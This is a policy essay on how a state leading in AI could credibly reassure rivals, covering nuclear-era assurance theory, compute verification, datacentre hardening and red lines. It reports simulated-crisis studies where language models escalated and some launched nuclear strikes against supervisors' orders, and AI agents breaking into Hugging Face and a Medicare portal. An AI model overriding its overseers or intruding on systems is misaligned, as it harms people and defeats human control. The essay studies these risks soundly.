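Non-proliferation assurances are the closest precedent for AI, because the nuclear powers promised restraint while keeping their weapons. They refused to write the promises into the Non-Proliferation Treaty and often attached conditions, which left many recipients dissatisfied. The United States later hinted that it might use nuclear weapons in response to chemical or biological ones, which seemed to contradict its earlier statements.

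Knopf also points out that promises to different countries can conflict. Keeping an arsenal ready to defend allies makes a promise not to use it look less sincere. A state with the best AI would have the same difficulty. Japan might want assurance that American AI was ready for a war with China, but that assurance would make China less likely to believe an American promise of restraint.

### How a stronger threat can weaken the promise

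*Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't* (Pauly, 2024) describes an "assurance dilemma" within a single threat. Whatever a state does to make the threat more believable can make its promise not to punish compliance less believable. For example, moving bombers closer to a country shows that an attack is possible, but it may also convince the country's leaders that the attack will come whatever they do.

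Pauly thinks this helps explain why powerful states are so bad at coercion. Between 18 and 31 per cent of American threats have succeeded, depending on how researchers count. He gives three reasons why a target might expect punishment even after it gives in.

A state may doubt that giving in to a demand will bring relief if the coercer has other demands. South Africa's apartheid government believed that giving up its nuclear programme would bring no relief from sanctions, because other countries were also punishing it for apartheid. China could reason similarly about American controls on chip exports if it thought Washington would find another reason to keep them.

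A state's promise of restraint is also hard to believe when someone else could carry out the punishment. On Pauly's account, Iran negotiated over its nuclear programme only after the threat of an Israeli attack had receded, the opposite of what one would expect if threats alone produced the concession. With AI, that other party could be a company. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without orders from the American government, which could not have honestly promised that they wouldn't.

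Finally, a concession may give the coercer information that leads to new threats. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq destroyed its banned weapons programmes and let inspectors in, but it disclosed only what it thought its enemies already knew. Saddam Hussein came to believe that nothing would end the sanctions, and told his advisers that Iraq could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors".

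Muammar Qaddafi agreed to give up Libya's nuclear programme in 2003, after the United States had invaded Iraq. Although this looks like a success for threats, the invasion and Saddam Hussein's capture made Qaddafi ask for more assurances. American and British officials reassured him partly by showing him how much they had learned from the smuggling network that supplied him. In 2011, American and British aircraft helped to overthrow him.

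Iran's 2003 cutback in nuclear weapons work fits the theory less well, because it came under a severe military threat when nobody was trying to assure Iran of restraint. Pauly replies that the concession was only partial and that Iran moved to work it could more easily deny. This seems right, but it also means that a severe enough threat can get some compliance from a target that has little faith in the promise.

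### An experiment on power and restraint

In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021) tested a similar idea on 1,028 Americans. Participants read about an imaginary crisis in which China demanded that the United States recognise its claim to the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus. If the United States refused, China would pressure American forces in the East China Sea.

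The researchers randomly varied two details. Some participants read that China was militarily superior in the region, and others that the United States was. Some read that China had kept an earlier deal with Vietnam over other islands, and others that it had later pressed Vietnam for more. Participants then rated how likely China was to carry out its threat and to cause trouble even if it got the islands, and how firmly the United States should resist.

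| What participants thought | Effect of Chinese superiority | Effect of China keeping its earlier deal |
|---|---|---|
| China would carry out its threat (five-point scale) | +0.45 | No clear effect |
| China would leave American forces alone if it got the islands (five-point scale) | −0.21 | +0.35 |
| The United States should resist (four-point scale) | −0.20 | −0.25 |

In this experiment, power made China's threat more believable and its promise less so, as the theory of the assurance dilemma predicts. The effect on the threat was about twice as large as the effect on the promise, so on balance a stronger China was more likely to get its way. A record of restraint made the promise more believable without making China look weak.

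Cebul and colleagues suggest that this may be because participants were initially unsure about China's threat, so extra power could make it more convincing. When everyone already believes the threat, more power may do little except undermine the promise. A state with a very large AI lead could be in that position. The experiment can't show this, because its participants were members of the public answering questions about islands, and national leaders might react differently to a threat to their own survival.

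### What the leader may want later

A government can make an honest promise and later break it because it has become more powerful. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, and James Fearon made it one of his main explanations for war in a 1995 article. It can arise when a concession itself shifts the balance of power. When Czechoslovakia gave the Sudetenland to Germany in 1938, it also gave up its border fortifications, which made the next demand much harder to refuse.

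With AI, the leader's own research could shift the balance, so the rival could fall behind without conceding anything. Suppose that overthrowing the rival's government would be worth 100 to the leader. If an attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success and would bring losses of 60 either way, its expected value is minus 50, and a promise not to try is easy to keep. If better AI raises the chance to 90 per cent and cuts the losses to 20, the expected value rises to 70. The leader would then give up an expected gain of 70 by keeping its promise, even though its aims have not changed.

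A good reputation only partly solves this. It can show that the leader has limited aims today, but as Cebul and colleagues acknowledge, commitment problems can cause war even without uncertainty. Reputation would help only if losing it hurt the leader more than breaking the promise would benefit it, which in this example means a loss of more than 70.

The problem is much more serious for a rival without nuclear weapons than for one with a well-protected arsenal. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon concludes that even a state with enormous advantages from AGI could not safely invade a country with such an arsenal. Goldstein and Salib reach much the same conclusion. If he is right, the cost of attacking Russia or China would never fall anywhere near 20.

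Karl Mueller, writing in the same collection, stresses that leaders act on what they believe about AI, so a nuclear power that wrongly expects to lose its deterrent may distrust the promise just as much as one that expects this correctly. But if AI advances in many small steps, as Mazarr expects, the leading country may never gain enough power at once to make breaking the promise attractive.

### Telling military AI from civilian AI

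A rival might trust the promise more if it could see that the leader was building AI only for peaceful purposes. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in Kreps and colleagues' collection, doubt that a rival could verify this. They say AI lies in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses are often technically identical and closely mixed. A company can use a model to find and fix flaws in its own software, and an intelligence service can use the same model to find flaws in a rival's.

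Nuclear technology also has two uses, since the centrifuges that enrich uranium for power stations can enrich it further for bombs. But it occupies a small part of the economy, its facilities are fairly conspicuous, and inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium. Even so, a rival may not feel safe. Iran became a threshold state, meaning that it was close to being able to build a bomb but hadn't built one. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability* (2026) argues that Iran's programme was supposed to give it leverage but invited attack instead. Brown University (2026) reported that by early March 2026 American and Israeli strikes had killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran's enemies had many other quarrels with it, so the case doesn't prove that an unused capability will always provoke an attack.

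Vaynman and Volpe's argument applies best to cyberattacks and propaganda, which need little besides a model and computers. Hunting missile submarines would also take large numbers of underwater drones and other sensors, which few businesses need. The leader might therefore find it easier to show that it was not preparing to destroy its rival's nuclear forces than that it was not preparing to attack the rival's computer networks.

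### Inspections that reveal too much

An inspection has to reveal enough to convince the rival without weakening the inspected state. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that this trade-off is the main obstacle to arms control. Under the ABM Treaty, satellites could avoid it because a photograph could show that a launcher or radar existed without showing how to build one.

It is hard to verify that a government is restraining its use of AI. Counting chips reveals too little. Inspectors with direct access to a model could copy its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and anyone who has the weights effectively has the model. The government's records of how it has used the model might list software flaws that it still hopes to exploit, and a tour of the datacentre would help a rival plan sabotage.

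Losing some of these secrets would make the leader's promise more believable, because a smaller lead would leave it less able to break it. But accepting that loss would mean giving up part of the capability the leader wanted to keep.

How much access the rival needs depends on what the leader is trying to prove. Showing that no very large model is being trained in a particular building might require only modest access, and technical methods may reduce that further. But no inspection of computers could rule out a plan to use AI against the rival, since the leader might make that plan later.

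### A promise never to overthrow a government

Suppose that a state with a large AI lead promises a nuclear-armed rival that it will never use AI to overthrow the rival's government. The promise would presumably rule out an invasion planned by AI, but it might not rule out millions of AI-written messages encouraging people to protest. The leading state would probably also want an exception in case the rival attacked first. That exception would turn a simple reassurance into one paired with a threat, and the rival would have to trust the leading state to judge who started the war.

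The rival should then look for evidence that an insincere leader would be unwilling to provide. Knopf cites Andrew Kydd's finding that reassurance works when it requires a large enough sacrifice to put off an aggressive state but does not leave the sender open to attack. Suppose being believed is worth 30 to the leader, and a step would make the leader lose 10 if sincere but 60 if secretly planning to overthrow the rival. Only a sincere leader would gain by taking that step. Either kind of leader would give a speech that sacrifices almost nothing, so the speech would not help the rival tell them apart.

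By this standard, a law against using AI for regime change is better than a speech, but not by much if the legislature could easily repeal it. The leader's past behaviour may be more informative. If the leader were the United States, the rival would notice that Qaddafi gave up his nuclear weapons programme and was later overthrown with American help, and that Washington left the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. The leader could also remove its spyware from the rival government's networks. The rival could check some of this, but it would never know whether it had found everything.

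The most convincing step today might be for the leader not to build the sensors and interceptors it would need to defeat the rival's nuclear forces. A leader that hoped to overthrow the rival would be giving up much more than one that didn't. This step would also leave the leader no more exposed to nuclear attack than it already is.

Five years later, much of this evidence might be worthless. A new government could have repealed the law, and inspectors who examined today's models would have learned little about their successors. The leader might have begun to build the sensors. Restraint would then depend on the consequences the leader could still face for breaking the promise, such as lost trade with the rival, less cooperation from allies, opposition at home and, above all, nuclear retaliation.

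AI could weaken some of these too. If AI let the leader make what it now imports, the leader would lose less from a break in trade. In the earlier example, breaking the promise had become worth 70. If the leader would lose 1,000 from retaliation, a 10 per cent chance of it would deter an attack, but a 5 per cent chance would not. The rival therefore has good reason to care more about protecting its submarines than about the wording of the promise.

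### How states lived with each other's nuclear weapons

Nuclear powers have lived for decades with rivals that could destroy them, without either side first having to prove its good intentions. One could argue that people who doubt promises of restraint on AI are asking for more certainty than states have ever had.

The Cold War precedent is encouraging, but the situation was tolerable mostly because of mutual assured destruction, which Cebul and colleagues think also made the superpowers' promises of restraint seem believable. A state could also keep its promise simply by not attacking, so every year without an attack made the promise a little more believable. Changes in the other side's forces were often slow and visible enough for a government to respond.

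Nuclear weapons are also of little use for small acts of aggression, such as influencing an election or stealing from a bank, so a government's rivals don't need much assurance that it won't use them that way. AI could be useful for both, and a rival's own nuclear weapons would do little to protect it from a long series of such attacks.

Most countries never had nuclear weapons and could not retaliate against the states that did. Their experience is a better guide for a country that falls behind in AI and has no deterrent of its own. Some relied on a nuclear-armed ally. Knopf reviews three statistical studies which found that such an alliance made a country modestly less likely to seek its own bomb, though the effect did not appear in every version of the analysis. Britain and France built their own weapons despite having a nuclear-armed ally. A country that doubts both the leader's promise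 and its allies' help would have a similar reason to build its own advanced AI.

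## Ways to reassure a rival without giving up AI

The country that leads in AI could back up its promises by letting a rival check some of what it does, and researchers have begun to work out how. Most of their proposals deal with computing power, because inspectors can count chips more easily than they can find a copied model, which fits on a few disks.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, split verification into four checks. Inspectors need to confirm that the computing a state declares took place, that it obeyed the rules, that the declared datacentres did nothing else, and that there are no undeclared datacentres. A state that wants to cheat will target the weakest check, so if three checks would each catch a violation nine times out of ten and the fourth only three times out of ten, the whole system would catch about three violations in ten.

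### Declarations of use

A declaration is a state's own account of which models its datacentres train and run, and how much computing each job takes. It proves little by itself, but it gives inspectors specific claims to check. Vague declarations are easier to fake. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think a state could probably fake a declaration that gave only high-level information about each job, for instance by splitting one large job so that it looked like several small ones.

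Inspectors could ask for enough detail to repeat some of the declared jobs on computers they trust. Suppose one job in a hundred is falsely declared and repeating a job always exposes a lie. Repeating 300 randomly chosen jobs would then find at least one false declaration about 95 per cent of the time.

Two computers can round numbers differently and give slightly different answers, so a cheat could blame a mismatch on rounding. According to *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), current software for running AI models gives identical results, down to the last bit, if the inspector knows the relevant conditions. That makes the excuse much weaker for running models, though training them is a separate problem.

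Repeating a job shows that it took place but says little about whether its purpose was peaceful.

### Registers of chips and their locations

A register would list every advanced chip, its owner and the building it is in. It would show a rival roughly how much computing power the leader has, but not what the leader uses it for. The obvious way to cheat is to keep some chips off the list.

That should be hard to do with new chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that one company, TSMC, makes nearly all advanced processors, three companies make the memory they need, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to the datacentre.

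Chips already in use are more of a problem. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but it identified the buildings for only 15 per cent. It was looking for large sites and used public sources, so intelligence agencies could presumably do better. Still, Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. Satellites reliably find datacentres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. A million missing H100s would fill about a hundred 10-megawatt datacentres.

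A state could also hide a large site. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that somebody could train a model under the sea on the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, but only under demanding conditions. Disguising the datacentre as an ordinary industrial building would be easier, because nobody would notice the deliveries or the staff. A whistleblower might then be the inspectors' best chance of finding it. Baker and colleagues think whistleblower programmes could start with little preparation, but their success would depend on how many people knew the secret and how loyal those people were.

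### Monitoring of large training runs

A rival may fear the leader's next model more than its current one, and so want to know whether a datacentre is training anything. Training causes a regular rise and fall in the power a datacentre draws from its electricity supply, about once a second, because thousands of chips calculate together and then use less power while they exchange results.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter on a datacentre's power supply. When the operator made no attempt to hide training, their method detected at least 96 per cent of training runs and gave a false alarm 1 per cent of the time. Of the eight disguises they tried, only extreme variation in the amount of work per step was effective. It hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations, but over a whole day the meter still caught at least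 87 per cent of the disguised runs.

In small-scale tests, the operator also needed 93 to 267 per cent more computing to get the same training result with the disguise. At those rates, a run that would normally occupy 10,000 chips would need about 19,000 to 37,000 to finish in the same time, and a state would have to hide or explain the extra chips. The main weakness of this evidence is that the power readings came from a mathematical model, not a real datacentre.

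Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used real hardware, though only one chip and a very small model. A sensor clamped to the chip's power cable recorded the current during permitted work, and software then flagged any readings that looked different. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary use, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, a 10,000-chip datacentre with a sensor on every chip would give inspectors more than 1,100 false alarms an hour.

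An operator could also spoil the recordings of permitted work that set the alarm threshold. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings, the system stopped detecting the best-hidden training and gave no sign of a fault. Inspectors would therefore have to make sure that nobody trained a model during the recording. The tests also left out a disguise that had cut detection to 43 per cent in an earlier study.

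Measuring the amount of hidden computing is harder than detecting training. An operator can make each calculation use less energy, for example by choosing a different number format, and use the saved energy for secret work. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) measured this on Nvidia's A100 chips. In the worst case, a power meter alone could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 per cent of the machine's capacity. The figure can exceed 100 per cent because the hidden work may use a faster number format than the one the operator declared.

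When inspectors could also repeat the declared work under the tightest restrictions, the figure fell sharply to 5.9 per cent. In a 100,000-chip datacentre, that is the work of 5,900 chips. Baker and colleagues count anything that uses thousands of chips for several months as large-scale AI, so a serious project might still fit within the margin of error.

None of these meters would show a rival what the leader was doing with the models it already had. To learn more, inspectors would need a record of the data going in and out of the leader's datacentres. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording fingerprints of all the traffic at the point where a datacentre connects to the outside world. Inspectors would still have to compare these fingerprints with the declarations.

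### Inspections that return only a verdict

Arms inspectors have had to learn one fact about a weapon without learning everything about it. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned one Soviet missile, the SS-20, but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) explains that inspectors told the two apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads.

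Something similar might work for AI, using Confidential Computing, a security feature of some chips. In the procedure Baker and colleagues describe, the two sides first agree on a test program and examine its code. The inspected state then supplies its model and the inspectors supply their questions, both encrypted, and the chip lets only the agreed program read them. The program returns "pass" or "fail", with a digital signature to show that the result is genuine. Britain's AI Security Institute has used this technology to run confidential safety tests in a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined.

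Pass-or-fail tests would leak very little information about the model. Each answer reveals at most one bit, so a thousand tests reveal at most a thousand bits, while a model made of a trillion eight-bit numbers contains eight trillion. But one bit can matter a great deal if it shows whether the model can break a particular defence, so the two sides would also have to negotiate over the questions.

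Passing the test would show only that the tested model had the required property on that day. The state might have another model that it never submitted. If it knew the questions in advance, it could also train the model to pass. Otherwise, it would have to trust that the questions were fair. China might also suspect a back door in an American chip, and Baker and colleagues expect current versions of the technology to be hackable. They suggest building small computing clusters that both sides can guard.

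Fujimoto and Benz's deeper objection is that AI has no equivalent of a neutron count, a physical measurement that experts on both sides accept, to reveal a harmful outcome before it happens. Research into how models work internally may eventually provide one, but it is not yet mature enough to convince everybody.

### Joint off-switches

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, use "Off Switch" to mean all the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure that the world would need to halt dangerous AI work on demand. Both work at MIRI, which wants such a halt. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), describes one version. Inspectors would continuously check how declared sites used their chips. If inspectors could not be sure that a group of chips was being used within the rules, the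 state would have to turn those chips off, and inspectors would confirm that they stayed off.

This last part is probably the easiest in the field to verify. Scher and Thiergart note that a state could take the chips out of their racks and stack them on a table. A more automated version would use chips that stop working unless they regularly receive a new licence. Koopmanschap and Barten found kill-switches of some kind in four of the eight treaty proposals they compared.

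An off-switch would show that the parties could stop declared AI work, but not that they would. A state could cheat by keeping chips in an undeclared building, which the switch wouldn't reach, or by disabling the licence check.

The two states would also have to agree on who could use the off switch. If both had to consent, a state that was breaking the rules could refuse. If either could turn off the other's AI, each would have a weapon against the other's economy. As a compromise, they might let either side trigger the switch but have it stop AI in both countries. A government would then hesitate to use it over a minor suspicion, since it would lose its own AI too. This would work less well with a country that was far behind and had little to lose. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, which makes abuse less likely but may delay a response.

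### Limits written into a model's instructions

The leader could instruct its models to refuse any request to help attack the rival's nuclear forces, and publish the instructions. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors might one day verify a similar rule, such as a requirement to train widely used models to uphold international agreements. Inspectors could rerun a sample of declared computing jobs to check that the answers came from a model with the promised limits.

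The state could cheat very easily by keeping another copy of the model with different instructions or by training the refusals out of a copy, and a small team might need only a few chips to use it. Special chips might eventually make it possible to prove that every copy of a model was running only on approved hardware, but they would have to be much more secure than today's chips. Until then, a leading state that planned to attack would lose almost nothing by publishing the instructions, so publishing them should not reassure a rival much.

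Even an honest government can't be sure its models will obey. Fujimoto and Benz describe experiments in which language models played national leaders or military agents in simulated crises. Models from several companies escalated, sometimes suddenly, and in one study some launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's commands. The experiments were games with older models, so they are weak evidence about what a current system would do in a real crisis.

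### Whether to harden a datacentre

Inspections would help a rival see what was happening in a datacentre, but the leader would still have to decide how well to protect the building against attack. Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) depends on datacentres staying exposed to sabotage. Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy takes the opposite approach: the United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. The aim is to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes, rather than to win the race or slow it down. A country has less reason to strike early if it can survive its rival's lead.

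Suppose a rival would lose 100 if the leader achieved dominance. The rival would lose 40 by attacking the leader's datacentres, and the attack would have a 60 per cent chance of success. The rival is 80 per cent sure that the leader is making a bid for dominance. Attacking now is worth 0.8 × 0.6 × 100 − 40, or 8. But if the datacentres stay exposed, the rival can wait and attack only if the bid turns out to be real. Waiting is worth 0.8 × (60 − 40), or 16, so the rival waits.

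If the leader starts moving its datacentres into shelters that will make any later attack useless, the rival no longer gains anything by waiting, so it attacks before the shelters are ready.

| Situation | Value of attacking now | Value of waiting | Rival's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datacentres stay exposed | 8 | 16 | Wait |
| Shelters under construction | 8 | 0 | Attack |
| Shelters under construction, but the rival is only 50 per cent sure of a bid | −10 | 0 | Hold back |
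| Shelters under construction, but the rival would lose only 60 | −11 | 0 | Hold back |

MAIM relies on the patience in the first row, which depends on the rival being able to recognise a real bid in time. Arnold and other critics doubt that it can. If it can't, it gains nothing by waiting, even when the datacentres are exposed, so it attacks.

The last row applies the Rideout idea with the roles reversed. Frelinger and Mueller are advising the United States, which would have less reason to attack China if it were more resilient. But American resilience doesn't reduce what China expects to lose from American dominance. For China to hold back for the same reason, it would have to become resilient too, and the United States would have to accept that it could no longer easily sabotage Chinese AI.

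A government following MAIM would therefore leave its datacentres open to attack by other states, but still protect them from criminals and terrorists. Barnett and Scher point out that the acceptable range of security is narrow, because it has to be strong enough to keep models away from non-state groups but weak enough for foreign governments to watch and sabotage the project. Choosing a medium level of protection isn't enough, because a gap that lets in a foreign spy may also let in a thief.

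A government following Rideout would presumably add protection, backup power and spare capacity. The table suggests that it should do this early, before its rival thinks dominance is close, and quickly, to shorten the period of greatest danger. Reducing the rival's suspicion first would also help, because in the example the rival attacks during construction only if it is more than about 67 per cent sure of a bid for dominance.

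American policy advice already leans towards protecting AI infrastructure, mostly for reasons unrelated to a bid for dominance. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) warns that a failure at a datacentre could disrupt government and defence. ARI (2026), an advocacy group, wants the government to designate the AI sector as critical infrastructure. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that countries prepared for repeated AI accidents could overtake the country that won the initial race. These are sensible reasons to protect a datacentre, but the construction would look the same in Chinese satellite images whatever the motive.

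### Mazarr's mix of promises and resilience

Mazarr calls his alternative "Resilient Equilibrium". It has four parts:

- The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. They might also cooperate against dangers they both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons.
- The United States would gather much better intelligence on foreign AI, on accidents and on who was behind attacks.
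- It would keep investing in AI so that it didn't fall far behind.
- It would make its datacentres and the rest of society harder to disrupt, and keep enough ways to retaliate that no attacker could expect to get away with it.

Mazarr breaks with MAIM by replacing a threat to attack with a promise not to. He agrees with Frelinger and Mueller about resilience, but puts more emphasis on what to tell the rival. He is trying to move China from the second row of the table to the third. He also thinks the most likely dangers are separate incidents, such as a cyberattack by criminals or an AI that escapes control, which bombing a rival's datacentres would not prevent.

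Mazarr's proposal is contradictory because it calls for the United States to be open about its intentions but also to hide parts of its AI infrastructure as a protective measure. A register of chips is supposed to rule out hidden datacentres. If China found one, it couldn't tell whether the Americans had hidden it to keep it safe or to cheat.

The leader could avoid most of this problem by protecting its datacentres without hiding them. Inspectors can read a power meter as easily underground as in a warehouse if they know where the site is. Publishing the location gives an attacker a target, but Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were despite a similar risk, and suggest protecting datacentres with shielding and deterrence. A state could also give up some secrecy in return for the right to build thicker walls, and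 a treaty might allow both sides to harden their declared sites on the same schedule.

### Copied software and better algorithms

Sceptics think all these measures have the wrong target. Fujimoto and Benz point out that AI is digital, advances can come from small laboratories, and the technology may change faster than diplomats can negotiate. They suspect it may be too early for AI arms control. They would begin with confidence-building measures, which make each side's activities more open without limiting them.

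The objection about copying is partly right, since no inspector can prove that a state has deleted every copy of a model. The usual reply is that a copy still needs physical chips to run. Running millions of copies at once takes a great deal of hardware, which inspectors have some chance of finding, but a single team using a few copies needs far less. Baker and colleagues admit that small-scale use could be dangerous and that most of their methods would miss it.

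Better algorithms make monitoring harder more slowly. Suppose a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train today and improvements halve that number every year. After four years it would take 6,250, too few for satellites to find reliably. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden datacentres will fail first as the number falls, and they expect the monitoring of known sites and the tracking of new chips to last much longer. This is a reason to start tracking chips early, because nobody will have to search later for chips that were registered from the beginning.

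Baker and colleagues think inspections should concentrate on the newest and most capable systems, so that other countries have time to prepare defences before the same abilities spread. They don't claim that limits on computing can last for ever. If preparing those defences took too long, governments could limit chip production or large experiments on new algorithms, at considerable cost.

This answer works fairly well for a rival that fears being dominated, because the same improvements would usually help the leader's large, declared datacentres too, so a small hidden one would tend to stay behind them unless it had a secret algorithm of its own. It works less well for a rival that fears being attacked, because a hidden datacentre could run a model that was two years out of date and still good enough to shut down a power grid.

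## What makes a response threshold workable

A response threshold is the point, defined by harm, conduct or capability, beyond which a state will respond in a stated or expected way. Inspectors and spies can give a government some information about a rival's AI, but the government still has to decide which findings would make it respond. It also has to tell the rival enough about the threshold for the rival to avoid crossing it.

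### What a threshold can measure

*Crossing the Red Line*, by Robinson, Diehl and Pack, describes two red lines that leaders drew in 2012. President Barack Obama threatened to retaliate if Syria used chemical weapons, and the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, drew a line on a chart to mark the stage of uranium enrichment that Iran must not pass. Obama's threshold was an act, whereas Netanyahu's was a capability that Iran might never have used.

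Obama set his red line for Iran at a nuclear weapon, while Netanyahu set his at the capability to make one. Hymans and Gratias trace the difference to Netanyahu's underlying assumption that having enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb is more or less the same as having a bomb.

A threshold for AI could measure any of five things:

| What it measures | Example | Evidence needed | When the evidence arrives |
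|---|---|---|---|
| Effects | An attack cuts off a city's power | Damage reports, and proof of what caused the damage | After the harm |
| Kind of act or weapon | Someone releases a germ designed with AI | Forensic proof of what the attacker did and used | Usually after the act |
| Target | An intruder enters a nuclear command network | Records of which systems the intruder entered | On detection, perhaps before any damage |
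| Intent | A state orders an attack, as opposed to losing control of a test | Orders, intercepted messages or an agent's logs | Late or never |
| Capability | A rival's AI can break into well-defended systems | Tests of the model, inspections or spying | Before any harm, but only as an estimate |

A government that waits for effects before responding will usually know what happened, but people will already have suffered. If it responds to a capability instead, it may prevent the harm, provided its estimate of the capability is right and the rival meant to do harm.

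The choice of threshold also determines which incidents count. When OpenAI's agent got into the Australian Medicare portal, it did little damage, so a threshold based on effects would not have covered it. A threshold that protected all government computers would have required a response. One based on intent would have made Australia wait for OpenAI's records.

Officials may prefer capability because it seems countable. Lebovic (2016) argues in *Red Lines and Green Lights* that American debates about the nuclear balance paid too little attention to Soviet goals, which determined whether a numerical gap mattered. He sees the same preference for tangible indicators in policy towards Iran. A government that counts a rival's chips could repeat this mistake, although goals are harder to observe than chip numbers and can change sooner.

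### Limits that both sides can recognise

The main European armies of the Second World War did not use poison gas on each other's troops. Schelling thought this limit lasted partly because it was simple. Enemies who were not speaking to each other could both understand "no gas". To allow some gas, they would have had to agree on how much, where and against whom, and they had no way to do that during the war.

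Thomas Schelling concluded that limits hold best when they are conspicuous and mark a difference in kind, because each side can then expect the other to notice the same stopping place. A river or a border works well. So does the line between conventional and nuclear weapons, even though the smallest nuclear weapons are less destructive than a large conventional bombing raid.

By this standard, "no AI agents in nuclear command networks" is a promising limit, while "no AI attack that does more than a billion dollars of damage" is a poor one. Attackers can't predict damage that precisely, victims would argue over the total, and nobody can explain why $1.1 billion of damage should start a conflict when $0.9 billion did not.

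The war in Ukraine suggests that rivals can sometimes manage with less clear-cut limits. *Averting acute escalation in Russia's war against Ukraine* describes flexible ground rules that developed piecemeal through threats and restraint. But the governments involved had years to learn what the other side would tolerate, and they were watching tanks and missiles, which are easier to see than software.

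### Advancing without crossing the line

A clear limit can still fail if a rival takes what it wants without quite crossing it. Altman (2018), in *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence*, gives the example of a robber with a gun who meets a rich man holding his wallet. The robber can shoot him and take the wallet, threaten to shoot unless he hands it over, or just grab it and bet that he won't fight to get it back. The last option is a fait accompli, a limited gain taken without permission in the hope that the victim will let it go.

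Russia bet that it could seize Crimea in 2014 without starting a war. States have seized islands 36 times since 1918, and by Altman's count only the Falklands seizure led to war. No third country fired a shot to defend the victim in any of these cases. A believable threat to fight a full invasion therefore doesn't make a threat to fight over an island believable.

These gains tend to come where the line is unclear. The doctoral thesis *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis* (Altman, 2015) found that two-thirds of all land grabs since 1918 targeted a geographical grey area, such as an ambiguous border or an island awkwardly placed between two countries. In its theory, a challenger can exploit a red line that is arbitrary, imprecise, impossible to verify, or incomplete (leaving open another route to the same end).

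Careful wording reduces imprecision, but Altman warns that a clear declared policy is "no panacea". He often prefers a tripwire, such as the Western garrisons in West Berlin during the Cold War. They were far too small to hold the city, but the Soviet Union could not have taken it without attacking them. But sending in tripwire troops can itself provoke the other side.

All of this evidence concerns territory, which a state takes in distinct steps. An AI capability can grow a little every month, and no single month's growth may seem worth a fight. Schelling described the same tactic in a child who has been told to stay out of the water. The child dips his feet in, then stands up, then wades about, and his parents never find a clear point at which to object.

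In 2019, for example, the Trump administration began to treat any reduction in Iran's "breakout time" as unacceptable, according to Brewer and Nephew's *The new red line on Iran will fail*. Breakout time is an estimate of how long Iran would need to produce enough material for one bomb, and it was then a year. Iran shortened it by enriching uranium further and installing faster centrifuges. By the end of 2021 it was probably as short as a month, according to Brewer and Miller's *A Redline for Iran?* (2021). The United States did not bomb Iran's enrichment plants until June 2025.

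Brewer and Miller also point out that Iran would have needed another year or two to turn the material into a weapon that a missile could carry. Inspectors did not track that work, so it would have been much harder to detect and stop. The United States therefore watched enrichment partly because it was easier to detect.

Uncertain measurement makes gradual growth harder to deal with. Suppose a government plans to respond when a rival reaches 50 on some scale of AI capability. The rival improves by two points a month, and the government's estimates can be wrong by five points in either direction. If the government waits until it is certain the rival has reached 50, it may respond as much as five months late. If it acts as soon as an estimate reaches 50, it may attack a rival that is still two and a half months short of the line and might have stopped there.

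### Precise lines and deliberate ambiguity

A government can leave its threshold vague so that a rival doesn't know how far it can safely go. Hendrycks and Khoja defend this by comparison with domestic law, which relies on words like "reasonable" without defining them. They say tax law is one of the few areas that avoids such words, and that it is particularly fragile as a result. Good tax accountants can find ways around precise rules. But a court decides what is reasonable when two citizens disagree, whereas China and the United States would each decide for themselves how much automated research is reasonable.

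How well ambiguity works depends partly on how much the punishment would hurt. Suppose each point of capability is worth 1 to the rival, up to a maximum of 70, and that crossing the line always brings punishment but doesn't undo the gains. The rival either knows that the line is at 50 or knows only that it is equally likely to be anywhere from 30 to 70.

| Cost of punishment to the rival | Line at exactly 50 | Line somewhere between 30 and 70 |
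|---|---|---|
| 100 | Stops just short of 50 | Stops at 30 |
| 30 | Stops just short of 50 | Goes all the way to 70 |

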